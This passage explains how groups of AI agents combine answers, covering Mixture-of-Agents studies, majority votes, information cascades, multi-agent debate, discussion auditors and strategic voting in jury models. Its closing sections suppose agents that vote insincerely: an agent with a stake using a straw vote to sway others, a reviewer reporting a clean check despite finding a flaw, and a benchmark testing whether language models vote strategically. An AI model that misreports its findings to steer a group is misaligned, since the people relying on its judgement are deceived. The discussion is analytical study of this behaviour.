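The assumption about clones is unrealistic for employees but not for AI models. A company can rank the available models and run the best one ten times. The ten best agents are then copies of one agent, much as in Hong and Page's proof. One argument for mixed groups is that these copies will all get stuck on the same problems, so adding a few slightly weaker models should help more than adding further copies.

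This is an argument rather than a proof, because AI models break two of the theorem's other assumptions. When a model's output is partly random, it may fail once and succeed on the next attempt, so copies of the same model do add something. A model can also make a solution worse, as when a reviewer breaks working code. Assuming that agents never do this is reasonable only where each change must pass a reliable check, such as a good set of tests, before it is kept.

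Suppose there is such a test. On each attempt, model A has a 0.9 probability of success for 80 per cent of problems and 0.05 for the rest, while model B has a 0.6 probability for every problem. A single attempt succeeds 73 per cent of the time for A and 60 per cent for B. Two attempts by A solve 81 per cent of problems, while one attempt by each model solves 89 per cent. A alone would need more than ten attempts to reach 89 per cent.

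Without such a test, a weaker model's mistakes can do harm, so whether mixing models still pays is an empirical question.

### Mixture-of-Agents and its single-model rival

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities*, arranged several models in layers. Each model receives all the answers from the previous layer and generates its own. Using only openly available models, the system scored 65.1 per cent on AlpacaEval 2.0, compared with 57.5 per cent for GPT-4 Omni. The benchmark uses a version of GPT-4 to compare responses to everyday requests with reference answers, and the score is the share of comparisons the system wins.

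The system that beat GPT-4 Omni used many more outputs than a single model does, so its win may not have come from mixing models. *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compared mixed and single-model versions that used the same number of responses. In the mixed version, six models each wrote one response and a seventh call, to Qwen1.5-110B-Chat, merged them. In the single-model version, called Self-MoA, the strongest of the six, WizardLM-2-8x22B, wrote all six responses and the same Qwen model merged them. Self-MoA won 65.7 per cent of its comparisons, and the mixed version won 59.1 per cent.

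Both systems used the same number of outputs, although some models need more computing per output than others. But WizardLM alone scored 53.1, while the six models averaged about 37, so the mixture replaced five good responses with much worse ones. Self-MoA's score is also barely above the 65.1 that Wang and colleagues reported for their own mixed system, so the size of its lead depends on which mixture it is compared with. Wang and colleagues had also tried a single-model version and got a different result. Li and colleagues suspect that they used a weaker model.

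Li and colleagues also tried three small models with different strengths: a general one, one for code and one for mathematics. They tested 13 mixtures of six outputs on MMLU (general knowledge), CRUX (predicting what code does) and MATH (competition problems). The general model merged the outputs in every mixture and in the version of Self-MoA shown here:

| Source of the six outputs | MMLU | CRUX | MATH |
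|---|---|---|---|
| One output, task's best model, not merged | 66.2 | 49.5 | 69.6 |
| Two from each model | 67.9 | 42.9 | 64.4 |
| Best of the 13 mixtures on that task | 68.9 | 47.0 | 67.6 |
| Six from the task's best model | 69.0 | 50.8 | 68.4 |

Self-MoA, which merged six outputs from the best model for each task, beat every mixture on every task, though by only 0.1 points on MMLU. But it had an advantage, because it relied on someone knowing which model was best at each task and switching to it. On a task that combined them all, where each model was best at one part, two mixtures beat Self-MoA by 0.17 and 0.35 per cent. On MATH, merging six outputs was worse than using a single output from the mathematics model, because the general model that merged them was weaker at mathematics.

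Across more than 200 experiments, Li and colleagues found that results improved with both the quality and the diversity of the outputs, but that quality mattered more. They tested models from 2024 and had an AI model write each final answer, so their results don't show how well a majority vote would do.

### How often does a mixed vote beat its best member?

In *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?*, Donghwan Kim (2026) put 500 questions from MMLU-Pro to 30 models and analysed the 356 on which every model gave a readable answer. Kim then formed every possible group of two, three or four models, 31,900 in all, and compared each group's majority vote with its best member.

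In every group, another member correctly answered at least one question that the best member got wrong, so the group could in principle have beaten its best member. Yet the vote did so in only 10 per cent of the 4,060 groups of three. Hindsight partly explains this low figure, because Kim picked the best member using the same questions. When he picked the best member on half the questions and compared it with the vote on the other half, the vote beat the best member in 18.7 per cent of groups.

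The vote usually lost, even though it used three answers to the best member's one. Kim did not compare it with three answers from the best member. He also included every possible trio, however unequal, so the 10 per cent figure doesn't measure how often a carefully chosen panel would win. Groups of four never won under his main rule, largely because he counted two-two ties as wrong. When he took the most common answer instead, 4.5 per cent of them won.

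Kim mainly asked whether common measures of diversity can identify the groups that gain from voting. Groups of three whose members disagreed more gained less, with a rank correlation of −0.67. This is because less accurate models disagree more, so picking the models that disagree most tends to select bad ones. Differences in the best member's accuracy and the group's average accuracy accounted for 92 per cent of the variation in disagreement.

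For two models, accuracy and disagreement are tied together exactly:

average error rate = share of questions both get wrong + ½ × share only one gets wrong.

If two models are each wrong on 20 per cent of questions, and exactly one of them is right on 20 per cent, then both are wrong on 10 per cent. If exactly one is right on 40 per cent, they are never both wrong. At a fixed average accuracy, more disagreement of this kind means fewer shared errors, so it is meaningless to ask whether the disagreement or the reduction in shared errors helps.

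After Kim adjusted for the best and average accuracy in each group, groups with more shared errors gained less, with a rank correlation of −0.43. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, the correlation was −0.55. It stayed negative in almost all of his checks, but its strength varied a lot, and it nearly vanished in a pool of Chinese models. Shared errors were also of little use for predicting which groups would gain. Given one group that gained and one that didn't, choosing the one with fewer shared errors would be right about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

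### A comparison at equal accuracy

Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, reports much better results for mixed groups. His panel consisted of Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5. On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME mathematics competition, a majority vote with one answer from each model was 70 per cent accurate, while self-consistency with 32 samples of Qwen was 43.3 per cent accurate.

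The panel beat Qwen with an eighth as many outputs, but Qwen wasn't the best model on the panel. Removing Qwen raised the panel's accuracy from 70 to 77 per cent, while removing the Claude and Kimi models lowered it to 50. Much of the panel's lead over Qwen may therefore come from having stronger members.

Liu ran another test that removes this advantage. He compared groups of two, three or four answers that came either all from one model or each from a different model. He averaged the results over the four models so that both kinds of group had the same average member accuracy. On the 2024 problems, the mixed groups were 12.5 to 16.7 points more accurate, or about four or five of the 30 problems. On the 2025 competition and on GPQA, mixing made little or no difference (−0.8 to +3.6 points).

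The mixed groups' errors did overlap less. The average correlation between errors was 0.68 for samples of one model, 0.52 for Qwen models of different sizes and 0.47 for models from different families. Using different models from the same developer accounted for most of the drop.

Some of Liu's scores are oddly low. His panel was right on 46 per cent of MMLU-Pro questions, while Kim's 30 models averaged 75 per cent on a sample from the same benchmark. Liu looked at the six GPQA questions on which all four models gave the same answer and were marked wrong, and found that two of the answers were right but in an unexpected format. Such grading mistakes would affect both the measured accuracy and the measured overlap of errors.

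Liu's matched test isolates the effect of diversity, but it doesn't test the choice a team faces, because a team that has ranked its models would copy the best one, not an average one. Liu acknowledges that the panel's vote doesn't beat its strongest member when the members are very unequal, and he considers the vote most useful when nobody knows which model is strongest.

### Accuracy gap against overlap

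For a group of three, one can state exactly when mixing pays. Let A be the best model, and B and C the others. The majority differs from A only when B and C are both right and A is wrong, or both wrong and A is right. The mixed vote therefore beats A if and only if

questions only A gets wrong > questions that B and C get wrong but A gets right.

Questions that all three get wrong don't affect the comparison, because the group fails on them either way. The table shows three possible panels on 100 questions, of which A gets 20 wrong:

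| Errors of B and C | Only A wrong | B and C wrong, A right | Mixed vote wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 each, little overlap | 6 | 4 | 18 |
| 25 each, more overlap | 3 | 5 | 22 |
| 35 each | 6 | 10 | 24 |

In the second row, B and C are as accurate as in the first, but they share more of A's errors and so correct fewer of them. In the third row, they correct A as often as in the first, but they more often outvote it with an error they share. A wider accuracy gap usually raises the right side of the inequality, and more overlap with A's errors lowers the left side. Li and colleagues' six-model mixture has the first problem, because its average quality is low. When the models are equally accurate, as in Liu's matched test, only the second problem remains.

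The inequality compares the mixed vote with a single answer from A, which is equivalent to a vote of three copies of A only if the copies always agree. If A's answers vary, the right comparison is with the errors of a majority vote over three samples of A. With more than two possible answers, the mixed group has an extra chance of avoiding a wrong majority, because B and C may both be wrong but choose different wrong answers.

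If a reliable test can identify a correct answer, B and C can no longer outvote A, so the right side of the inequality drops to zero. The weaker models are then worth including if they solve more of the problems A fails on than extra attempts by A would at the same cost.

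## Agents that discuss before they vote

In the votes described so far, each agent answered alone. If agents read one another's answers before they vote, one may supply a fact that the others lacked or notice a mistake. They may also copy a mistake, and then their votes no longer correct one another.

### Sharing evidence

*Deliberation and the Wisdom of Crowds* (Dietrich and Spiekermann, 2024) models discussion as an exchange of sources, such as facts, arguments or intuitions. Each source has a number, positive if it supports one option and negative if it supports the other. Voters add up the numbers of the sources they have and vote for the option the total favours. In a discussion, each voter has some chance of sharing a source, and each listener has some chance of taking it in.

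A majority vote without discussion can waste evidence in three ways. It counts a widely known fact many times, gives a voter with strong evidence no more weight than one with weak evidence, and misses conclusions that follow only from combining what different voters know.

Suppose agents A, B and C each have one source, and positive numbers favour the correct answer:

| Evidence of A, B and C | Vote without discussion | Only A's evidence spreads | All evidence spreads |
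|---|---|---|---|
| +3, −1, −1 | wrong, 2–1 | right, 3–0 | right, 3–0 |
| −1.5, +1, +1 | right, 2–1 | wrong, 3–0 | right, 3–0 |

In the first row, discussion gives A's strong evidence its proper weight. In the second, the evidence as a whole favours the correct answer, and the majority is right before discussion. But if the discussion spreads only A's source, B and C each add −1.5 to their own +1, which leaves them at −0.5, and all three agents vote for the wrong answer.

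Dietrich and Spiekermann also prove a jury theorem for votes before discussion and another for votes after it. In both, even an unlimited number of voters can do no better than one person who has every source. With five sources of a particular reliability, that person is right about 87 per cent of the time.

Without discussion, the majority is sure to approach this limit if each voter has each source with a probability above 0.87. The threshold is high because voters need all five sources, and 0.87⁵ is about one half, so a lower probability could leave most voters without the full set. Discussion lets voters acquire sources they lack. If they start with each source only 20 per cent of the time but absorb 85 per cent of what others share, they still lack a given source 0.8 × 0.15 = 12 per cent of the time. They therefore have each source with a probability of 0.88, just above the threshold.

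The same paper identifies four situations in which discussion can make the majority less accurate:

- The voters' evidence doesn't overlap at first.
- Voters are very bad at sharing but very good at absorbing.
- Some sources are much easier to share than others.
- Some sources are much easier to absorb than others.

In each case, some evidence spreads much further than the rest and the vote overcounts it, as in the second row of the table. The third case could easily arise in code review, because an agent can quote a misleading comment in one line, while an argument that traces data through four files is hard to summarise.

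The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that groups whose members already know and think much the same gain little from discussion. Copies of one model that read the same code are such a group, although one copy may still find an argument that the others missed. Agents that have searched different files or run different tests have more to share.

### How a wrong answer cascades

Agents that see one another's answers but not the evidence behind them can all follow an early mistake. Suppose several agents judge a function in turn. Each sees all earlier answers and runs its own check, which is right 70 per cent of the time, independently of the other checks. When the evidence is evenly balanced, an agent goes with its own check.

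1. The first agent reports what its check found.
2. The second does the same. If its check contradicts the first answer, the evidence is balanced, so it follows its own check.
3. If the first two answers agree, the third agent should repeat them even if its own check disagrees, because two checks outweigh one.
4. The fourth agent sees three matching answers, but the third contained no new information. It still has two checks against its own, so it repeats the answer too, as does everyone after it.

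This is an information cascade. If the first two agents are both wrong, which happens 9 per cent of the time, every later agent is wrong too. The first two are both right 49 per cent of the time. If they disagree, the third and fourth agents are in the same position as the first two were.

| Number of agents | Majority right, separate answers | Majority right, answers in sequence |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.784 | 0.784 |
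| 5 | 0.837 | 0.819 |
| 9 | 0.901 | 0.840 |
| 101 | above 0.999 | 0.845 |

Answering in sequence doesn't make a group of three less accurate, because the third vote can't change the result once the first two agree. Larger groups lose more accuracy, because a cascade soon starts and further agents then add no information. Agreement also becomes less informative. When four agents all agree, they are wrong about 3 per cent of the time if they answered separately and about 16 per cent of the time if they answered in sequence.

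Collecting all the answers before showing any of them would help. Passing on the result of each check along with the answer would also help, because the fourth agent could then see that the third agent's check disagreed. Telling agents to reason more carefully wouldn't help, because every agent here already acts sensibly.

Numerical estimates can converge in a similar way. In the earlier example, the true value was 10 and the estimates were 6, 12 and 15, with a mean of 11. If each agent moves nine tenths of the way to the mean, the estimates become 10.5, 11.1 and 11.4. The individual estimates are now more accurate on average, but the mean is still 11. The agents also appear to agree closely, although the range of their estimates no longer includes the true value.

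*Networked crowds answer tricky questions poorly* describes laboratory experiments with a version of the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously over several rounds and see some information about others' answers. Participants influenced one another substantially, even though they learned very little about each other and even on purely logical questions. The group's final accuracy depended strongly on how tricky the question was, meaning how likely people were to answer it confidently but wrongly. Most of the learning came from participants who had been willing to say they were undecided, which an AI agent cannot do if it must always give an answer.

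### How multi-agent debate works

Multi-agent debate is a common way of making AI agents discuss a question. Du and colleagues proposed it in 2023, and He, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Minority Sentinel*, credit them with showing that it can improve factual accuracy and reasoning. A typical version has four steps:

1. Each agent answers the question alone.
2. Each agent receives the question again, together with other agents' answers, and writes a new answer.
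3. The agents repeat the second step for a fixed number of rounds.
4. A majority vote on the last answers decides the result.

Comparing a debating group with a single agent can overstate the benefit of debate, since the group's advantage may come entirely from the final vote. The proper comparison is with a vote on the answers the agents gave before debating.

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, made this comparison on seven benchmarks, which covered arithmetic, school mathematics, medicine, formal logic, two kinds of common-sense question and judgements about which AI response people prefer. They used five copies of a small model and varied who could see whose answers. The table gives average accuracy in per cent:

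| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.1 | 62.0 |
| Vote among five, no debate | 76.9 | 72.4 |
| Two rounds, all agents see all answers | 73.8 | 69.3 |
| Five rounds, all agents see all answers | 70.5 | 67.6 |
| Two rounds through a central agent | 65.5 | 60.9 |

The plain vote had the highest average for both models, although it used five answers and a two-round debate uses fifteen. For Qwen, the gap between voting and debate depended on the task. Voting scored 99 per cent on arithmetic, against 76 for a two-round debate in which every agent saw everything, and 94 against 89 on school mathematics. On the other five benchmarks, the two methods were within three points of each other, and debate was ahead more often.

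Choi and colleagues also tested a larger model, Qwen2.5-32B, on two of the benchmarks, and voting and the best form of debate did almost equally well. When they gave the copies of the small model different roles, such as doctor and psychologist, two rounds of debate scored 84.2 per cent on medical questions, compared with 82.4 per cent for voting, but voting did far better on school mathematics.

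### Why debate may not improve accuracy

Choi and colleagues explain their results with a model in which each agent assigns a weight to every possible answer. The agent gives each answer with a probability equal to that answer's share of the total weight. After each round, the agent increases each answer's weight by the number of agents it can see, including itself, that gave that answer.

Suppose an agent has a total weight of S and a probability p of answering correctly. It sees N answers from agents that are, on average, equally likely to be right. It expects to add Np to the weight of the correct answer and N to the total, so its expected new probability is

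(Sp + Np) / (S + N) = p.

Some debates make an agent more likely to be right and others less likely, but on average its chance of being right doesn't change. A quantity like this, whose expected next value always equals its present value, is called a martingale. Choi and colleagues conclude that the majority vote accounts for essentially all of the gain in accuracy.

In this model, debate can also make a majority vote less accurate. Five agents that each have a weight of 4 on the correct answer and 1 on a wrong one are individually right 80 per cent of the time, and their majority is right 94.2 per cent of the time. After one round in which every agent sees all the answers, each is still right 80 per cent of the time, but the majority is right only 92.0 per cent of the time. The agents have all added the same five answers to their weights, so their errors are now correlated. In the arithmetic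 experiment, the accuracy of the vote fell from 99 to 76 per cent, close to a single agent's 81, as one would expect if debate had led the agents to share their mistakes.

The result depends on the assumption that agents only count answers, so right and wrong answers have the same influence, whatever reasons come with them. If each correct answer instead added 2 to the weights in the example, an agent's accuracy would rise from 80 to about 85 per cent after one round. If each wrong answer added 2, accuracy would fall to about 74 per cent.

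Debate thus helps when right answers persuade agents more often than wrong ones do. This may happen when agents can check a proof or run a test, and may not when the wrong answer is more plausible. Choi and colleagues found that agents' average accuracy stayed roughly flat from round to round, so neither kind of answer had much of an advantage in their tests. They tested small models from 2024. Newer models may be better at recognising sound arguments, but they may also argue more convincingly for wrong answers.

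In another test, they prevented agents from changing an answer once it was correct. This raised accuracy on formal logic after five rounds from 50 to 68 per cent. Nobody could use this method in practice, because it requires knowing the answers. They therefore tried two other rules, telling agents either to keep an answer that matched the previous round's majority or to adopt the majority's answer 30 per cent of the time. Both rules improved the average results of debate, but neither raised Qwen's average above the 76.9 per cent from a plain vote.

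### Conformity and stubbornness

To measure the effect of discussion on individual agents, one has to count changes in both directions. Let a be the share of agents that are right at first, c the share of wrong agents that switch to the right answer, and s the share of right agents that switch to a wrong one. Average accuracy rises if and only if

(1 − a)c > as.

If 80 per cent of agents start out right and discussion corrects 40 per cent of the wrong ones, discussion does harm when it misleads more than 10 per cent of the right ones. The more accurate the agents are at the start, the less conformity the group can tolerate before discussion does harm.

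A paper by He and colleagues cites an experiment by Wu and colleagues in which weak models corrected only 3.6 per cent of their biased positions during debate, and takes this as a sign that agents give up correct judgements to follow the majority. But a low rate of correction could equally mean that agents stick to their first answers. Showing conformity would require data on how often agents that were right changed their answers.

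Even if discussion makes individual agents more accurate, it may not have helped the group. If five agents are each right 80 per cent of the time and all adopt the majority's first answer, each becomes right 94 per cent of the time. But the group's answer is the same one a vote would have given without any discussion.

This also explains how similar models can lock in an error. He and colleagues report that Estornell and Liu proved in 2024 that a majority can lock in an error when models' errors are highly correlated. Suppose three models with similar training meet a misleading question, and two give the same wrong answer for similar reasons. The third model sees two agents that seem to confirm each other. If it adopts their answer, the result of the vote stays the same, but the user no longer sees any disagreement.

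Agents in a shared workspace can pass on errors without seeing each other's votes. Suppose one agent wrongly writes in a project's notes that an earlier function removes dangerous characters from user input, and three reviewers read the note and approve the code. Their three approvals rest on one unchecked claim, much as votes can rest on one opinion leader. If agents had to record who checked each claim and how, later agents could repeat the check. The debate experiments are little guide to how common such errors are, because their agents exchanged answers to self-contained questions.

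### Reading the discussion instead of counting votes

A discussion leaves a record of which agents changed their answers and why, which may help identify cases in which the minority is right. A study by He and colleagues tested this with GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 on 1,754 questions from six benchmarks on science, mathematics, common sense, misconceptions and language. The models answered alone and then debated for two rounds. They ended split two to one on 686 questions, and the minority was right on 175 of these. The majority vote was 74.3 per cent accurate overall. Choosing the right side in every split would have raised this to 84.3 per cent.

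They then trained a small program, built from decision trees, to estimate from 22 features of the discussion how likely the minority was to be right. The features included how often each side's reasoning was endorsed, whether the minority held its position, and whether it introduced new arguments. When the estimate exceeded a threshold, the program overturned the vote.

| Method | Wrong votes corrected | Right votes overturned | Change in accuracy |
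|---|---|---|---|
| Always follow the minority | 175 | 511 | −19.2 points |
| GPT-4o reads the discussion and decides | 70 | 94 | −1.4 points |
| Trained program | 39 | 9 | +1.7 points |

GPT-4o found more of the majority's errors than the program did, but it overturned more right votes than wrong ones. The program did better because it rarely intervened. It worked best on school mathematics, where it corrected 11 errors and overturned no right votes. On questions about what a pronoun refers to, it corrected only one error.

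The gain of 1.7 points is probably too high. He and colleagues chose a separate threshold for each benchmark using the same predictions they then reported results on, and one benchmark had only 33 split votes. The best single threshold for all six benchmarks gave a gain of 1.1 points, but they also chose it after seeing the results. The program also depends partly on language models, since GPT-4o supplied eight of its features, although it still gained 1.4 points without them. The study compares ways of using a finished debate, so it can't show whether the debate was worthwhile.

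Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, present AgentAuditor, a system that examines the agents' arguments themselves. It splits each agent's reasoning into steps and merges steps that mean the same thing, producing a tree that branches wherever the agents' reasoning diverges. At each branching point, a model called the auditor receives the steps the agents share and the next few steps on each branch, and picks the branch with the better reasoning. In one example, the auditor rejected a branch that added an extra person to a word problem about sharing pizza.

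Models tend to side with the majority when they can see how many agents support each branch. Yang and colleagues therefore trained the auditor on questions with known answers, including some on which the majority was wrong, so that it couldn't rely on popularity. They tested it on three mathematics benchmarks and one general-knowledge benchmark, using four systems for organising agents, usually with three agents and three rounds. The agents were small models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. On average, the auditor was about 3.2 percentage points more accurate than a majority vote. With ordinary debate, it scored 59.9 per cent, against 56.3 for the vote and 55.9 for a model that judged the full answers.

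An auditor is worth using only if it corrects more wrong majorities than it overturns right ones. On school mathematics, AgentAuditor recovered the correct answer in 65 per cent of cases where only a minority of agents had it, and kept 97 per cent of the majority's correct answers. It therefore improves on the majority vote if there is at least about one such case for every 24 correct majorities. The judge recovered under 7 per cent and kept about 90 per cent, so it would help only if these cases outnumbered correct majorities.

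The auditor has fewer errors to correct when the agents are more accurate. On the same benchmark, it raised the accuracy of debate among 3-billion-parameter Llama models from 75.8 to 79.5 per cent, but among 7-billion-parameter Qwen models only from 93.6 to 94.1. Yang and colleagues also trained the auditor on training questions from the benchmarks they tested it on, so its advantage may be smaller on unfamiliar tasks. Neither the auditor nor He and colleagues' program can help when every agent agrees on the same wrong answer.

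### When should agents vote?

Agents should vote before any discussion if they are copies of one model, have the same material and can't check one another's claims. Computing power is then probably better used for additional separate answers than for a debate. More copies won't correct a mistake that the model usually makes, but in Choi and colleagues' model of debate, discussion wouldn't correct it either.

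If the agents hold different evidence, they should discuss that evidence as well as their conclusions before they vote. Suppose one reviewer has read the database code, another the login code and a third the test results, and a flaw is visible only to someone who combines all three. If the reviewers vote before discussing what they read, they can't find the flaw, however able they are.

A team often won't know whether discussion will help or hurt its decision, but it can vote both before and after with little extra work, since most debates begin with separate answers. The agents should submit their first answers before seeing any others, and their second answers before seeing how the others have changed theirs. If the majority changes, someone can check the discussion for the reason. A failing test or a newly found line of code is a good reason to accept the second vote, but the first vote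 is the better guide if the agents only cited one another's agreement.

Keeping both votes also lets the team compare them on past questions with known answers, and drop the discussion if the first vote does as well. All this assumes that agents report what they believe in both votes. An agent with a stake in the outcome may use the first vote to influence the others, as jurors can in a straw vote.

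## Voters who vote strategically

The theorems assume that each vote reflects the voter's own evidence. A sincere voter votes as it would if it were deciding alone. A strategic voter picks the vote that best serves its aims, given how the others vote. The two votes can differ even if the voter's only aim is for the group to be right.

A vote affects the result only when it is decisive, meaning that the other votes are split so that this one settles the outcome. A voter who cares about the result should therefore ask what is probably true if its vote is decisive. In that case, the way the others voted is also evidence, and it may outweigh the voter's own evidence.

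### When the split outweighs the evidence

Suppose three reviewers check functions, half of which are flawed, and decide by majority vote whether to block each one. Each reviewer's check independently reports a flaw in 90 per cent of flawed functions and in 40 per cent of sound ones. A flaw report multiplies the odds of a flaw by 2.25 (0.9/0.4). A clean report divides them by 6 (0.6/0.1), so it is much stronger evidence than a flaw report.

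If the other two reviewers follow their checks, the third reviewer's vote decides the outcome only when they disagree. Given one vote for "flaw" and one for "no flaw", the odds of a flaw are 2.25/6, or 0.375. If the third reviewer's own check also reports a flaw, the odds rise to 0.84, so the function is still more likely to be sound. The third reviewer should therefore vote "no flaw" whatever its check reports, even though it would block the function after a flaw report if it were deciding alone.

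| How the group decides | Flawed functions blocked | Sound functions accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority, all three follow their checks | 97.2% | 64.8% | 81.0% |
| Majority, one always votes "no flaw" | 81.0% | 84.0% | 82.5% |
| Block only if all three report a flaw | 72.9% | 93.6% | 83.3% |

The group becomes more accurate when one reviewer ignores its check. *Information Aggregation, Rationality, and the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (Austen-Smith and Banks, 1996) showed that sincere voting by everyone may not be a Nash equilibrium, even when all voters share one goal. In a Nash equilibrium, no voter can do better by changing only its own vote. Austen-Smith and Banks pointed out that most proofs of Condorcet's theorem had implicitly assumed sincere voting.

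The problem in the example comes from the voting rule. When two reviewers report a flaw and one reports none, the function is probably sound, but majority rule blocks it. A reviewer who votes strategically corrects for this, but wouldn't need to under a better rule. Under the rule in the last row, a reviewer's vote is decisive only when both of the others report a flaw, and in that case the reviewer does best by following its own check.

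Majority rule causes no such problem if the number of voters is odd, the voters are equally competent whichever option is correct, and the options are equally likely beforehand. When a vote is decisive, the other votes are evenly split and the evidence behind them cancels out, so the voter should follow their own evidence.

### Unanimous juries

A unanimity rule gives jurors a much stronger reason to vote against their evidence. Feddersen and Pesendorfer's *Convicting the Innocent* (1998) studied juries that convict only if every juror votes guilty and otherwise acquit. Suppose there are twelve jurors and the defendant is equally likely to be guilty or innocent. Each juror independently receives a signal, a private piece of evidence that is right 80 per cent of the time.

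A juror whose signal points to innocence can affect the verdict only if the other eleven all vote guilty. If they follow their signals, this happens in about 8.6 per cent of trials of guilty defendants and about two in 100 million trials of innocent ones. Eleven guilty signals put the odds of guilt at 4¹¹ to 1. The juror's own signal reduces them to 4¹⁰ to 1, or about a million to one, so the juror should still vote guilty.

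Every juror can reason this way, but if they all voted guilty regardless of their signals, the eleven guilty votes would no longer be evidence of anything. In equilibrium, jurors with a guilty signal vote guilty, and jurors with an innocent signal vote guilty with some probability s. Write p for the accuracy of a signal. A juror then votes guilty with probability

g = p + (1 − p)s if the defendant is guilty, and h = (1 − p) + ps if the defendant is innocent.

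A juror with an innocent signal will randomise only if both votes are equally good, which requires the other n − 1 guilty votes to cancel that signal exactly:

(g/h)ⁿ⁻¹ = p/(1 − p).

For twelve jurors and p = 0.8, this gives s = 0.81, so jurors whose evidence points to innocence vote guilty about four times in five. Each juror votes to convict an innocent defendant with probability 0.85, and all twelve do so with probability 0.85¹², or about 14 per cent.

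The table compares juries of different sizes. In the majority columns, a conviction needs two votes of three, four of six or seven of twelve, and sincere voting is an equilibrium in each case.

| Jurors | Convicts the innocent, unanimity, sincere | Convicts the innocent, unanimity, strategic | Acquits the guilty, unanimity, strategic | Convicts the innocent, majority | Acquits the guilty, majority |
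|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.8% | 7.9% | 37% | 10.4% | 10.4% |
| 6 | below 0.01% | 11.9% | 37% | 1.7% | 9.9% |
| 12 | below 0.01% | 13.9% | 37% | 0.4% | 1.9% |
| No limit | 0 | 15.7% | 37% | 0 | 0 |

When jurors vote strategically and must be unanimous to convict, a larger jury is more likely to convict an innocent defendant. As the jury grows, this probability approaches [(1 − p)/p] raised to the power p/(2p − 1), which is 15.7 per cent here. Each added juror could block the conviction, but adding jurors also makes everyone more willing to vote guilty, and the second effect is slightly stronger.

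These jurors convict whenever guilt is more likely than innocence, but real jurors are supposed to demand more. If jurors convict only when guilt is at least 90 per cent likely, a strategic jury of twelve under unanimity convicts 0.7 per cent of innocent defendants and acquits 65 per cent of guilty ones. Under majority rule, it convicts 0.4 per cent of the innocent and acquits 1.9 per cent of the guilty, so unanimity produces more of both errors.

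Feddersen and Pesendorfer's model predicts that both kinds of error disappear as the jury grows, for every fixed conviction threshold except unanimity. Strategic voting can therefore make up for a badly chosen threshold. If conviction requires nine tenths of the votes and signals are 80 per cent accurate, a very large sincere jury acquits almost every guilty defendant, because only about 80 per cent of jurors vote guilty. Strategic jurors adjust their votes to the threshold, so they convict.

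### Is strategic voting to blame?

The economist Andrew McLennan pointed out in 1998 that if voters share one aim, the combination of voting strategies that is best for the group is also an equilibrium. If one voter could get a better result by switching strategy, the whole group would benefit, so the combination couldn't have been the best. So if sincere voting makes a large group reliable, some equilibrium must make it at least as reliable. Bad equilibria can exist too. If all twelve jurors always vote innocent, no single juror can change the verdict, so no one has a reason to vote differently.

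The unanimous jury fits this argument. When guilt and innocence are equally likely, twelve sincere jurors under unanimity reach the right verdict 53 per cent of the time, because they acquit almost everyone. The strategic jurors in the table are right 74 per cent of the time, although they convict more innocent people. A single juror would be right 80 per cent of the time, and a majority vote of the twelve would be right 99 per cent of the time, so the main problem is the unanimity rule.

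In reply, *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (Coughlan, 2000) argues that this model leaves out two features of real trials. One is the possibility of a mistrial. Many courts require unanimity to acquit as well as to convict, so a divided jury results in a mistrial. A juror's vote is then decisive only when the other eleven all vote guilty or all vote innocent. If the juror's own signal points to innocence and the others vote sincerely, the other eleven are about four times as likely to all vote innocent as to all vote guilty. If avoiding a mistrial is equally valuable in both situations, the juror should follow the signal and vote innocent.

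This restores sincere voting, but twelve sincere jurors with separate signals would all agree in only 7 per cent of trials, so nearly every trial would end without a verdict. Coughlan also let jurors talk before they vote, as real jurors do. They can hold a straw vote, a practice ballot that doesn't count. If they want the same verdict on the same evidence, each has good reason to report their signal honestly. Everyone then knows how many signals favour each verdict, and the whole jury can vote for the one that the combined evidence supports. Coughlan identified conditions under which sincere voting is an equilibrium and unanimity outperforms the other rules.

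A straw vote is less reliable when the voters want different verdicts on the same evidence. Suppose three reviewers check a function that has a 50 per cent chance of containing a flaw, and each check is right 80 per cent of the time. Two reviewers want to block the function if a flaw is more likely than not, and the third only if a flaw is at least 90 per cent likely. Two flaw reports and one clean report make a flaw 80 per cent likely. If the first two reviewers' checks disagree and the third honestly reports a flaw, the first two will block a function that the third wants to accept. The third reviewer therefore does better to report that its check was clean, even if it found a flaw.

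Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey (2000), in *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules*, tested the theory on people in groups of three or six, under majority rule and unanimity, with and without discussion before the vote. Under unanimity, a large fraction of subjects whose private evidence pointed to innocence voted to convict, roughly as Feddersen and Pesendorfer had predicted. But contrary to their prediction, groups made fewer wrongful convictions under unanimity than under majority rule.

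Both findings can be true because the rate of wrongful convictions under unanimity depends heavily on how often jurors vote against their evidence. With six jurors and signals that are 80 per cent accurate, jurors with an innocent signal vote guilty 63 per cent of the time in equilibrium, and the jury convicts 11.9 per cent of innocent defendants. If they did so only 30 per cent of the time, the jury would convict 0.7 per cent, compared with 1.7 per cent under majority rule. Jurors can therefore vote strategically quite often and still preserve most of the protection that unanimity is supposed to give innocent defendants.

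Feddersen later studied discussion and voters with ethical motives. In an interview for Chen's *Judging the Jury Vote* (2002), he said that unanimity didn't appear to promote discussion as well as some people had thought.

### What could make an AI agent strategic?

An AI judge that just reports what it finds is voting sincerely, so the sincere column of the table applies to it. A strategic agent adapts its vote to the voting rule and to what the others are likely to do. It might do so because its instructions tell it to, because its training rewarded votes that had certain effects, or because it has a stake in the verdict.

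The effect of instructions is the easiest to test. *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 600 small elections, each with five voters and three to five candidates. A language model casts one of the five votes. Its prompt contains the voting rule, the tie-breaking order, the other four ballots and a ranking of the candidates to treat as its own preferences. A program tries every ballot the model could cast and records which ones would elect a candidate higher in that ranking than the one who would win if the model voted sincerely.

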